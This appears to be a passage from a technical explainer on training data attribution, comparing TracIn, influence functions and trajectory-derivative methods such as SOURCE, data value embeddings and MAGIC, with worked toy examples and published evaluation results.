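TracIn divides the change in the query's loss over one training run among the training examples, whereas influence functions approximate dropping an example and retraining. Pruthi and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and they consider the comparison with retraining inferior when the data contain near copies of an example.

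Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, describe TracIn as assigning credit for the actual work done during training, and they call the leave-one-out effect the marginal influence. A builder who lays a quarter of a wall's bricks has done a quarter of the work, even if the others would have finished the wall without him. In the toy run, the step on the 1 lowered the query's loss by 3.38. If we skip that step, the run ends at 6 instead of 6.06 and the final loss is only 0.06 higher, because the later steps make up most of the difference. The two measures agree for the 10 only because no steps follow it. The leave-one-out effects add up to 12.2, about half of the total fall in loss, and they don't have to add up to the whole.

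Pruthi and colleagues also interpret TracInCP counterfactually, as an approximation of the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each of the checkpoints. Under this interpretation, TracInCP can score an example that was never in the training data. But it compares the model at a checkpoint with the same model one step later, so it still doesn't predict how a run with or without the example would have ended.

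Credit can be the more useful quantity. Wang and colleagues want to pay data owners for their contributions, and they describe their method as a "contribution accountant" for the model that someone actually trained. They object that values based on retraining describe an average over many possible models, but a leave-one-out comparison can avoid this problem by keeping the initial parameters and the order of the examples the same in both runs. Credit also shows when data mattered. For a query about mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that general web pages helped GPT-2 in the first few iterations, then hurt it, and eventually had almost no effect.

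Credit is also much more stable than leave-one-out effects. Sundararajan and Krichene trained a film recommender on 100,000 ratings from 943 people and measured how much each person's ratings helped the predictions for everyone else. They repeated this over ten random splits of the data and divided each person's mean contribution by its standard deviation. With leave-one-out effects, this ratio was below 0.49 for 90% of the people, so random variation was larger than the effect. With TracIn, it was above 76 for 90% of them. This is good evidence that one can measure credit precisely, but even a precise measurement of credit does not estimate the marginal effect.

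After training has converged, credit can keep growing even though the model hardly changes. Suppose the toy model has reached the mean of 4 and continues training on all four examples at once, with a learning rate of 0.5. The four gradients cancel, so $\theta$ stays at 4 and the loss on the query with value 7 stays at 4.5. Yet each step adds 2.25 to the credit of the 10 and subtracts a total of 2.25 from the credit of the other three. After 100 steps, the credit of the 10 has grown by 225, which is 50 times the query's loss. Sundararajan and Krichene saw this growth in a model that predicts diabetes progression when they extended training from 200 steps to 1,000.

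### The experiments of 2020

Pruthi and colleagues mainly tested TracIn by searching for wrong labels, a test Koh and Liang had also used. They changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, each to the wrong label that an earlier model had rated most likely, and trained a ResNet-56 on the result. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, the score of an image with itself as the query. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, because inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation.

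When an example is its own query, the dot product in TracInCP becomes the squared length of the example's gradient:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$$

The ranking therefore puts first the images with the largest gradients across the checkpoints. A wrong label tends to produce a large gradient until the network has memorised it, and by the end of training the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. TracIn used checkpoints from every 30th epoch, while the influence functions used only the final model, and this difference may explain much of TracIn's lead.

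The test shows that TracIn is good at finding wrong labels, but a method can rank badly fitted images first without predicting what would happen if one of them were missing. The test also doesn't measure the effect of one example on another, which *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) distinguishes from self-influence, a proxy for memorisation. Pruthi and colleagues found that correcting the labels near the top of the ranking improved accuracy more with TracIn than with the other methods, which confirms that TracIn found more of the errors. But they did not compare any image's score with the effect of removing it.

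The TracIn paper tested its gradient approximation on MNIST by comparing the estimated change in loss at each training step with the actual change for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. This comparison covers the total effect of a minibatch over one step, so it doesn't test how that effect is divided among the examples or what happens to it by the end of training.

Testing a method's predictions about retraining requires retraining the model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) assesses TracIn and other methods with the linear datamodeling score, now a standard measure. The score compares a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, as in the earlier test of ASTRA.

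## Why one-step effects do not add up to the effect on a whole run

TracIn measures how much an example lowers the query's loss in the steps that use it. Removing the example also changes later steps, because training then computes every later gradient, including those of other examples, at different parameter values. TracIn omits these later changes, which are part of the leave-one-out effect.

### How a shift passes from one step to the next

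Suppose we train twice with the same initial parameters and the same minibatches, once with the example $z$ and once without it. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the run with $z$, $\theta'_t$ those of the run without it, and $r_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ the shift between them. Write $L_t$ for the average loss on the minibatch at step $t$. The run with $z$ takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

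In the other run, we leave the place of $z$ empty and still divide by the original batch size $b$. Whenever the minibatch would have contained $z$, we therefore add back its share of the step:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta_t\nabla L_t(\theta'_t) + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta'_t)$$

Subtracting one step from the other gives

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta_t\left[\nabla L_t(\theta'_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\right] + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta'_t)$$

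The bracket is the change in the minibatch's gradient between the two sets of parameters. For a small shift, this is roughly $H_t r_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $\theta_t$. The gradient of $z$ is also nearly the same at both points, so

$$r_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + p_t$$

Here $p_t$, the push from leaving $z$ out of step $t$, is $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$ if the minibatch contains $z$, and zero otherwise. The matrix $I - \eta_t H_t$ describes how an ordinary training step changes an existing shift.

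The recursion becomes exact if we remove only a tiny fraction $w$ of the example's weight and let $r_t$ be the rate at which $\theta_t$ changes with $w$. At the end of training, $r_T$ is the trajectory derivative, which researchers also call unrolled differentiation. To estimate the effect of full removal on the query, we multiply $r_T$ by the query's gradient, $\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top r_T$. As with the influence function, we assume the rate stays constant up to full removal, but we use the Hessian of every minibatch during training instead of a single Hessian at the end.

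Optimisers that rescale the gradient need a different matrix. In their 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation, Bae and colleagues use $I - \eta_t P_t H_t$ for Adam, where $P_t$ contains the rescaling factors. They also multiply the push by $P_t$. They treat these factors as fixed, although removing an example would change them slightly.

### The terms missing from TracIn

Both runs start at the same point, so $r_0 = 0$. Applying the recursion three times gives

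$$r_3 = (I-\eta_2H_2)(I-\eta_1H_1)\,p_0 + (I-\eta_2H_2)\,p_1 + p_2$$

Each push passes through the matrices of all the steps that follow it. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,p_t$$

TracIn replaces every product of matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves only the sum of the pushes. It also multiplies each push by the query's gradient at that step, whereas the trajectory derivative uses the query's gradient at the end of training.

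Schioppa and colleagues criticise TracIn for this "additive" treatment of training. The formula leaves out how later training changes a step's effect, so the effect counts equally whether ten steps follow it or ten thousand. The order of the steps influences the total only through where TracIn measures the gradients. They illustrate the problem by imagining a change to the loss at a single step. TracIn's formula then has a single term, although the change should also affect every later step.

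Their Theorem 2 gives the missing part for stochastic gradient descent. In the notation used here, it is

$$r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t r_t$$

The paper states the theorem for adding weight to an example, which reverses the signs of $r$ and $p$. The theorem follows from writing the recursion as $r_{t+1} - r_t = p_t - \eta_t H_t r_t$ and summing over all steps. TracIn uses the sum of the pushes $p_t$. The sum of the terms $-\eta_t H_t r_t$ contains the changes in later gradients that the shift $r_t$ causes.

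To see how much the missing sum matters, Schioppa and colleagues continued training BERT on film reviews with extra weight on 16 examples. They compared the actual change in the parameters with the change each formula predicted. TracIn's formula had a larger error than the full formula at every weight they tried except the smallest, 0.0001. The full formula's advantage should be greatest for tiny changes, so rounding errors may have hidden the difference at that weight.

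### An example with two steps

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the problem. Both start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Step 1 trains on an example with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, step 2 trains on an example with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)^2$, and the query's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$.

Step 1 raises $a$ to 0.5 and leaves $b$ at 0. Step 2 pulls the two parameters together, so both end at 0.25. The query's loss depends only on $b$, so it stays at 0.5 during step 1 and falls to 0.281 during step 2. Idealised TracIn therefore gives example 1 a score of 0 and example 2 a score of 0.219.

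Without example 1, both parameters are still 0 when step 2 begins, so the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)^2$ is already zero and step 2 changes neither of them. The query's loss therefore stays at 0.5, which is 0.219 higher than in the original run, where example 1 made the loss at step 2 nonzero.

The recursion captures this. Leaving out example 1 gives a push of $(-0.5, 0)$. The Hessian of the loss in step 2 and the matrix that acts on the push are

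$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 0.5H = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the push into a shift of $(-0.25,-0.25)$, so part of a change in $a$ has become a change in $b$. The query's gradient at the end is $(0,-0.75)$, and its dot product with the shift gives a predicted effect of 0.1875. The predicted shift is exactly right, so the remaining error of 0.031 comes from treating the query's loss as linear in the parameters.

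| Estimate | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised TracIn | 0 | 0.219 |
| Trajectory derivative | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.219 | 0.219 |

The leave-one-out effects add up to twice the fall in the query's loss, because the model needs both examples to reduce that loss at all. More checkpoints would not help TracIn here. The gradient of example 1 always lies along $a$ and the query's gradient always lies along $b$, so their dot product is always zero. An influence function computed at the final parameters gives example 1 a score of 0.5625. This score is too large because the formula assumes a model at its minimum, and this one took only two steps. However, the score does reflect the connection between $a$ and $b$, because the inverse Hessian includes it.

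Similarly, a text that teaches a language model the vocabulary of chemistry might not improve its answer to a particular question, but it might allow the model to learn the answer from a later text.

### Later steps can erase an effect

Later training steps can also shrink the shift caused by an earlier one. In the toy model that predicts one number for everything, each example's loss has a curvature of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per step, every step therefore multiplies the existing shift by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

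This explains why the example with value 10 had such different effects in the two orders. When it comes last, leaving it out lowers the final $\theta$ by the full push of 3.94. When it comes first, the push is 5, but each of the three later steps halves it, leaving only 0.625. For a query with value 7, moving the 10 from last to first reduces its leave-one-out effect from 11.44 to 2.85 but raises its idealised TracIn score from 11.44 to 22.5. The score rises because the query's loss is higher at the start of training, so the step can reduce it more.

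For the order 1, 2, 3, 10, these are the scores of all four examples on the same query:

| Example | Idealised TracIn | Trajectory derivative | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 11.44 | 3.69 | 11.44 |

The trajectory derivative is close for the first three examples and far too low for the 10. It gives the correct change in the parameter for all four, but removing the 10 moves $\theta$ so far that a straight line approximates the query's loss poorly.

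### Three estimates under constant curvature

To compare the methods more generally, we can look at one direction in which the curvature $h$ stays the same throughout training. Suppose the example and the query both have a gradient of 1 at every step, and ignore the factor $1/b$. After $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the three estimates are

$$\text{TracIn: } \eta K, \qquad \text{trajectory derivative: } \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}, \qquad \text{influence function: } \frac{1}{h}$$

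The middle expression comes from a geometric series. The latest push counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of $1-\eta h$, the one before that by $(1-\eta h)^2$, and so on:

$$\eta\left[1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots + (1-\eta h)^{K-1}\right] = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates are:

| Curvature | Steps | TracIn | Trajectory derivative | Influence function |
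|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 3.95 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 4.88 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 500 | 99.3 | 100 |

When the curvature is 1, half of a push disappears within about seven steps. Old pushes fade as new ones arrive, so the total settles at $1/h$, which is the influence function's estimate. TracIn counts every push in full, so after 50 steps its estimate is five times too large. When the curvature is 0.01, half of a push remains after nearly 700 steps. Almost nothing has faded after 50 steps, so adding up the pushes is nearly right. The influence function describes where the parameters would settle if training continued for thousands more steps, so its estimate is about 20 times too large at step 50.

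TracIn therefore suits short runs and flat directions, and the influence function suits long runs and steep directions. The product $\eta h K$ determines which is closer to the trajectory derivative. If the product is much smaller than 1, the derivative is close to $\eta K$, and if it is much larger than 1, the derivative is close to $1/h$. The $1/h$ approximation requires a positive $h$ and a learning rate below $2/h$. Above $2/h$, each step overshoots by so much that the shift grows.

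Bae and colleagues derive the same two limits for neural networks by treating the average gradients and Hessian as constant over a stretch of training. They also point out that the trajectory derivative behaves much like a damped influence function, $1/(h+\lambda)$, with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so at a fixed learning rate the damping weakens as training gets longer. After 50 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the damped formula gives 0.83, 3.33 and 4.76 for the three curvatures. The true values are 0.995, 3.95 and 4.88.

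LiSSA uses the same series to approximate the inverse Hessian. In this simplified setting, $K$ training steps compute the same sum as $K$ terms of LiSSA with $\alpha = \eta$. Stopping training early therefore leaves the same gap as stopping LiSSA early, and the gap is largest in flat directions.

If all the gradients lay along one direction, TracIn's errors would not affect the ranking, because every score would be too large by the same factor. Real gradients have components in many directions. Suppose one example has a gradient of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, another has a gradient of 0.5 in a direction with curvature 0.01, and the query has a gradient of 1 in both directions. After 50 steps, TracIn gives the examples scores of 5 and 2.5, while the trajectory derivative gives them 0.995 and 2.44. TracIn reverses the order because it does not account for later training, which has erased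 most of the effect in the steep direction. The influence function gets the order right, but its scores of 1 and 50 greatly exaggerate the difference.

### Very long runs

If we keep training the toy model from its minimum of 4, on all four examples at once and with a learning rate of 0.5, leaving out the 10 adds a shift of −0.75 at each step. Each step also halves the shift from earlier steps, so the total goes from −0.75 to −1.125 to −1.3125 and approaches −1.5, which is the influence function's estimate. For the query with value 7, a shift of −1.5 gives an effect of 4.5. TracIn leaves out the halving, so the credit it gives the 10 keeps growing.

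*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a version of this limit for neural networks. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the run approaches a local minimum fast enough. It also assumes that the example's gradient at that minimum has no component in directions of exactly zero curvature, where its effects would otherwise keep accumulating. Under these and some further technical conditions, the trajectory derivative converges to the influence function plus a component in the zero-curvature directions. That component depends on the history of the run, so one cannot calculate it from the final model. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the component is zero and the trajectory derivative converges to the influence function.

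An experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete supported the theorem. Late in training, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9, and was higher for smaller learning rates. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the zero-curvature directions, so the part that influence functions miss barely affected the predictions. This result is encouraging for influence functions in long runs, but it comes from one small regression task and compares two estimates with each other rather than with retraining.

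### Negative curvature

In a direction where the loss curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the factor $1-\eta h$ is greater than 1, so each later step enlarges the shift. With a curvature of −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 1.01. After 50 steps, the trajectory derivative is 6.4, fairly close to TracIn's estimate of 5. After 500 steps, the trajectory derivative is about 1,440, but TracIn's estimate is only 50. The influence function gives −10 in both cases, which has the wrong sign.

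The earliest pushes now have the largest effects, whereas under positive curvature the most recent ones do. A push from the first of the 500 steps grows more than 140-fold by the end, while a push from the last step does not grow at all.

Curvature changes during real training, so this growth may not continue for a whole run. However, if a run settles at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* predicts that the trajectory derivative will grow without limit. Schioppa and colleagues also note that the shift can grow faster than the linear rate implied by TracIn's formula, and they prove a bound on how far two runs can diverge. Methods that replace each $H_t$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian cannot reproduce this growth, because that matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

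### Comparisons with retraining

Bae and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the results of retraining. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The table gives each method's linear datamodeling score:

| Method | Treatment of later steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA (fast version) | Replaces the products with the identity | 0.16 |
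| TracIn | Replaces the products with the identity, uses checkpoints | 0.20 |
| Influence functions | Assumes training reached a minimum | 0.30 |
| Approximate trajectory derivative | Approximates the products | 0.46 |

HYDRA is the closest method to compare with the trajectory derivative, because it also uses the query's gradient at the end of training and differs mainly in setting every Hessian to zero. Its low score is good evidence that the products matter, although the test removes half of the training data at once.

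The results for shorter runs also fit the geometric series. When Bae and colleagues trained networks for only 3 epochs on Fashion-MNIST and the concrete data, TracIn did better than influence functions, which had done better in the longer runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the learning rate was also lower, so the product of learning rate and number of steps was about 20 times smaller than in the longer run, and many more directions count as flat. But they had also corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in these datasets, so the length of training was not the only difference.

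The evidence was clearer in linear models, where influence functions were less accurate than the approximate trajectory derivative after a few epochs, and the gap narrowed as training continued.

### Where the trajectory derivative fails

The trajectory derivative includes the later steps, but it still describes a small change in an example's weight. The earlier model has the separate losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$. If its training starts at (0, 0) and visits each example ten times with a learning rate of 0.5, $b$ reaches 0.999. If we remove the second example, $b$ stays at 0, and the query loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$ rises by about 0.5.

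The trajectory derivative predicts a rise of less than 0.00001. Reducing the example's weight slightly makes almost no difference, because ten visits are still enough to bring $b$ close to 1. Only removing nearly all of its weight has a large effect. Idealised TracIn gives the example a score of 0.5, which is almost exactly right, since no other example affects $b$. The same problem could arise when a model is trained on a fact many times, because giving the fact slightly less weight would hardly change what the model learns.

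### In defence of TracIn

TracIn describes a single training run, and the recursion does not contradict that description. Schioppa and colleagues write TracIn as a formula for the derivative of the final parameters, but Pruthi and colleagues did not offer it as one, or as a prediction of what deleting an example and retraining would do. Schioppa and colleagues' criticism does apply to anyone who reads a TracIn score as such a prediction.

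In the two-step example, TracIn gives all the credit to the step in which the query's loss fell and none to the earlier step that made the drop possible. Someone who wants to pay the owners of training data might reasonably object to this, even if they have no interest in retraining.

Simple scores can still be useful when the task does not depend on a long chain of later steps. Bae and colleagues consider TracIn's connection to retraining unclear, but they note that it has worked for finding wrong labels and choosing data for fine-tuning. Schioppa and colleagues used influence functions, restricted to the directions of highest curvature, to correct a model's mistakes. They found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct one for that prediction, and trained for up to 50 more steps. For BERT on film reviews, this worked much better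 than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

They also tried a more realistic dataset of online comments, many of them wrongly labelled. They collected 14 misclassified comments and paired each with a highly ranked training comment that they judged to be mislabelled. Training on the corrected comment fixed the prediction after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs so that each misclassified comment got a correction meant for another. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the result fits the recursion, because the missing products usually stay close to the identity over a few steps with a small learning rate.

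## Differentiating through the whole training run

To compute the trajectory derivative, we multiply each example's push by the matrices $I - \eta_t H_t$ of all the steps that follow it. Carrying one push forward to the end of training takes about as much work as the training steps, so doing this separately for every example would save no work compared with retraining without each one. In 2019, Hara and colleagues avoided this by starting from the query and working backwards through the training steps.

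### Tracing a deletion backwards

Hara and colleagues save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the minibatch at every training step. After training, they set a vector $u$ to the query's gradient at the final parameters and go through the steps in reverse order. At step $t$ they do two things:

1. They add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}u^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$ to the score of each example $z$ in the minibatch.
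2. They replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$, which takes one Hessian-vector product.

At each stage of the pass, $u$ measures how a small change to the parameters at that stage would affect the query's loss at the end of training. TracIn uses the query's gradient at step $t$ in place of $u$.

In the earlier two-step example, $u$ starts as the query's final gradient, $(0, -0.75)$. The example in step 2 has the gradient $(0.5, -0.5)$, so its score is $0.5 \times 0.375 = 0.1875$. Multiplying $u$ by the matrix for step 2 gives $(-0.375, -0.375)$. The example in step 1 has the gradient $(-1, 0)$, so its score is also 0.1875. TracIn gave this example a score of 0, but the backward pass gives it a positive score because the matrix for step 2 makes the first entry of $u$ nonzero.

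One backward pass scores every training example, but only for one query. When Hara and colleagues looked for harmful training data, they used the average loss on a validation set as the query, so one pass was enough.

Hara and colleagues tested the backward method on random samples of 200 training examples, small enough that they could delete each example in turn and retrain with the same data order. For a network with two layers of eight units, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the estimated and actual effects was 0.75 on census data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on MNIST. Influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. For logistic regression, the backward method scored at least 0.93 on all three datasets, and influence functions scored between 0.70 and 0.85. These results test only the predicted shift in the parameters, because the "actual" effect was calculated by multiplying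 the true shift by the query's gradient. They leave out any error from treating the query's loss as a straight line.

### The cost of storing every step

The method needs a copy of the parameters from every step. For the GPT-2 run described earlier, with 124 million parameters and 9,536 steps, the copies would fill about 4.7 terabytes. If the model is trained with Adam, the method also needs the optimiser's two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to about 14 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact calculation of this kind for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

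Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch, which reduces both storage and computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the examples this version ranked as most harmful improved the model about as much as using the full version did. They concluded that one epoch is enough in practice. However, in their main experiment they trained normally for 19 epochs and left the chosen examples out only in the 20th, which is the epoch the shorter version retraces. The experiment therefore gives little information about the effects of the first 19 epochs. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) builds on the same method and tries to reduce its storage.

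### SOURCE: dividing training into segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, replace the full record of training with a handful of checkpoints. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. Take a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g$ for the removed example. The two quantities we need are

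$$S = e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\left(I - e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\bar g$$

The vector $r$ is the shift that builds up during the segment when we leave the example out. The matrix $S$ determines how much of an earlier shift survives the segment. Both come from the geometric series in the previous section, with $(1-\eta h)^K$ replaced by the nearly equal $e^{-\eta Kh}$. For three segments, the final shift is

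$$r_3 + S_3r_2 + S_3S_2r_1$$

Differentiating through the whole training run can trace a model's behaviour to an earlier stage of training, which the ordinary influence function cannot do. Suppose a model trains for 50 steps on one dataset and then for 50 steps on another, with a learning rate of 0.1. An example in the first dataset has a gradient of 1 in a direction where the curvature is 0.1. Leaving it out shifts the model by about 3.9 in that direction by the end of the first stage, ignoring the factor $1/n$. If the second dataset has a curvature of 0.01 in that direction, 95% of the shift remains after the second stage. If the curvature is 1, less than 1% remains.

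SOURCE can be computed without knowing which steps used the example, because it estimates the average effect over random choices of minibatch. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although each step starts where the last one ended. When the average gradients and Hessians change quickly, shorter segments improve the approximation but require more computation.

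Bae and colleagues approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, which gives them the curvature in each direction and lets them apply the two formulas to one direction at a time. With six checkpoints, the calculation takes six times as much computation as an influence function using EK-FAC. A faster version averages the parameters within each of three segments and takes three times as much.

One experiment tested two-stage training on handwritten digits. The network learned first from digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then from digits rotated by 30 degrees. Each method had to predict how removing data from the first stage would affect the final network's outputs on the 30-degree digits. SOURCE predicted this better than TracIn and influence functions. It also did better than both on the networks trained for only three epochs, where TracIn had beaten influence functions.

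### Embeddings that work for any query

A backward pass from one query has to start again for the next. Wang and colleagues, who define removal as leaving an example out of a single step, instead calculate each example's effect on the final parameters and store it. They call the result a data value embedding:

$$e(z) = \eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

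The vector $e(z)$ is the example's estimated effect on the final parameters. (The training step here sums the gradients in a minibatch instead of averaging them, so there is no factor $1/b$.) To estimate the example's effect on any query, we take the dot product of $e(z)$ with the query's gradient at the end of training.

To calculate the embeddings efficiently, they replace the Hessian of each minibatch with a sum of products of gradients, $\sum_z g_z g_z^\top$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$ at that step. They start at the last step, where the embedding is just the learning rate times the gradient, and work backwards. Along the way they maintain a matrix

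$$M = \sum_{z'} e(z')\,g_{z'}^\top$$

that sums over all the examples used in later steps. The embedding of an earlier example is then $\eta_t(g_z - Mg_z)$. The term $Mg_z$ is the part of the push that later training removes, and it tends to be large when later examples have gradients similar to $g_z$. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing. If many similar texts follow, the first one makes little difference to the final model, because the model would have learned the same things from the others.

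The replacement for the Hessian is a rough approximation. For a standard classification loss, it matches the Gauss-Newton Hessian on average if the labels follow the probabilities the model predicts. A model that has memorised its training labels does not meet this condition. Wang and colleagues also treat the layers separately and compress the gradients by random projection.

These simplifications make the method fast. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia language model, it produced 668 embeddings per second after training, while LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, processed 42 examples per second. Both used about 170 gigabytes of storage. However, the developer has to record each example's gradient during training, so the method doesn't work for models trained without that record.

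Wang and colleagues checked the embeddings on a small MNIST network trained for three epochs. They removed single examples, either from the last epoch or from all three, and kept the data order fixed. In both cases, the embeddings correlated strongly with the results of retraining, while influence functions correlated very weakly.

Wang and colleagues then used the method to study when data matters most. In Pythia's training, the examples with the largest estimated effects on the final model came from a short period at the start. Examples from the long stretch that followed had little effect, and the effects rose again towards the end. The late rise fits the recursion, since fewer steps remain to shrink the shift. To test the pattern, they chose training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation batch, but only during the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000. The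 resulting model was almost as good as one trained on selected data throughout.

That experiment supports the overall pattern, but not the score of any individual text. The method also applies the formula for plain gradient descent to models trained with Adam. Wang and colleagues found this effective in their experiments, but Ding and colleagues' results, described earlier, show that the same substitution can badly distort TracIn-style scores.

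### REPLAY: recreating the steps instead of storing them

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to run the backward pass exactly without storing every step. In the paper, a "metagradient" is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training. When that choice is the weight of each training example, the metagradient is the trajectory derivative.

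The REPLAY algorithm saves a few training states and recreates the others as needed. A state consists of the parameters and everything else the optimiser carries from one step to the next, such as Adam's running averages. Repeating training from a saved state produces exactly the same later states if the data order and all other sources of randomness stay fixed.

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and we divide each stretch of training into ten parts:

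1. Run all 1,000 steps, saving only states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Start again from state 900 and run to the end, saving states 900, 910, 920 and so on up to 990.
3. Start again from state 990 and save all ten states from 990 to 999.
4. Go backwards through these ten steps, then delete their states.
5. Start again from state 980, recreate states 980 to 989, and go backwards through those.
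6. When the last hundred steps are finished, return to state 800 and treat the hundred steps from there in the same way.

The computer keeps at most about 30 states in memory at once, instead of 1,000. It runs each training step three times and then goes backwards through it once. In general, with $k$ parts at each level, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes about as much computation as $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For the GPT-2 run with 9,536 steps, setting $k$ to 10 would reduce the storage from about 14 terabytes to about 60 gigabytes.

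Ilyas and Engstrom apply REPLAY to training examples in a method they call MAGIC. The backward pass works like the one in Hara and colleagues' method, but $u$ is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the whole state. At each step, automatic differentiation calculates how much the weight of each example in the minibatch affects the query's loss through that step, then updates $u$. Adding these contributions over all steps gives the derivative for every training example. Because the state includes Adam's running averages, the derivative also accounts for changes in Adam's rescaling factors, which SOURCE treats as fixed.

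### Testing predictions by retraining on random subsets

The main test for these methods is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it for a query $q$, we choose random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_M$ of the training data and train a model on each. Let $y_j$ be the query's loss, or another measure of the model's output, after training on $D_j$. We predict the change from the original model by adding up the scores of the removed examples, which gives a prediction $\hat y_j$. The score is the rank correlation

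$$\rho\left((\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_M),\,(y_1,\dots,y_M)\right)$$

averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means that the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means that its order is no better than chance.

Getting the order right does not require getting the sizes right. Take the toy model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, trained to its minimum, and a query with value 7. The influence function predicts the following changes in loss when we remove two examples at a time:

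| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −3.75 | −4.375 |
| 1 and 3 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 and 3 | −2.25 | −3.375 |
| 1 and 10 | 2.25 | 5.625 |
| 2 and 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 and 10 | 3.75 | 10.625 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the last prediction is only about a third of the true change.

SOURCE is the approximate trajectory derivative from the earlier Fashion-MNIST comparison. In that comparison, Bae and colleagues averaged the results of at least five training runs on each random half of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom removed much smaller fractions and kept the initialisation and data order fixed. The table gives MAGIC's results for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test TracIn, but they compared MAGIC with EK-FAC influence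 functions and with TRAK, a related method that uses compressed gradients. The last column gives the result they report for these existing methods.

| Method and test | Score | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, one trained model, half the data removed | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| SOURCE, average over ten trained models, half removed | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC, ResNet-9, 1% removed | 0.96 | – | 0.25 |
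| MAGIC, Gemma-2B, 1% removed | 0.97 | – | No better than chance |

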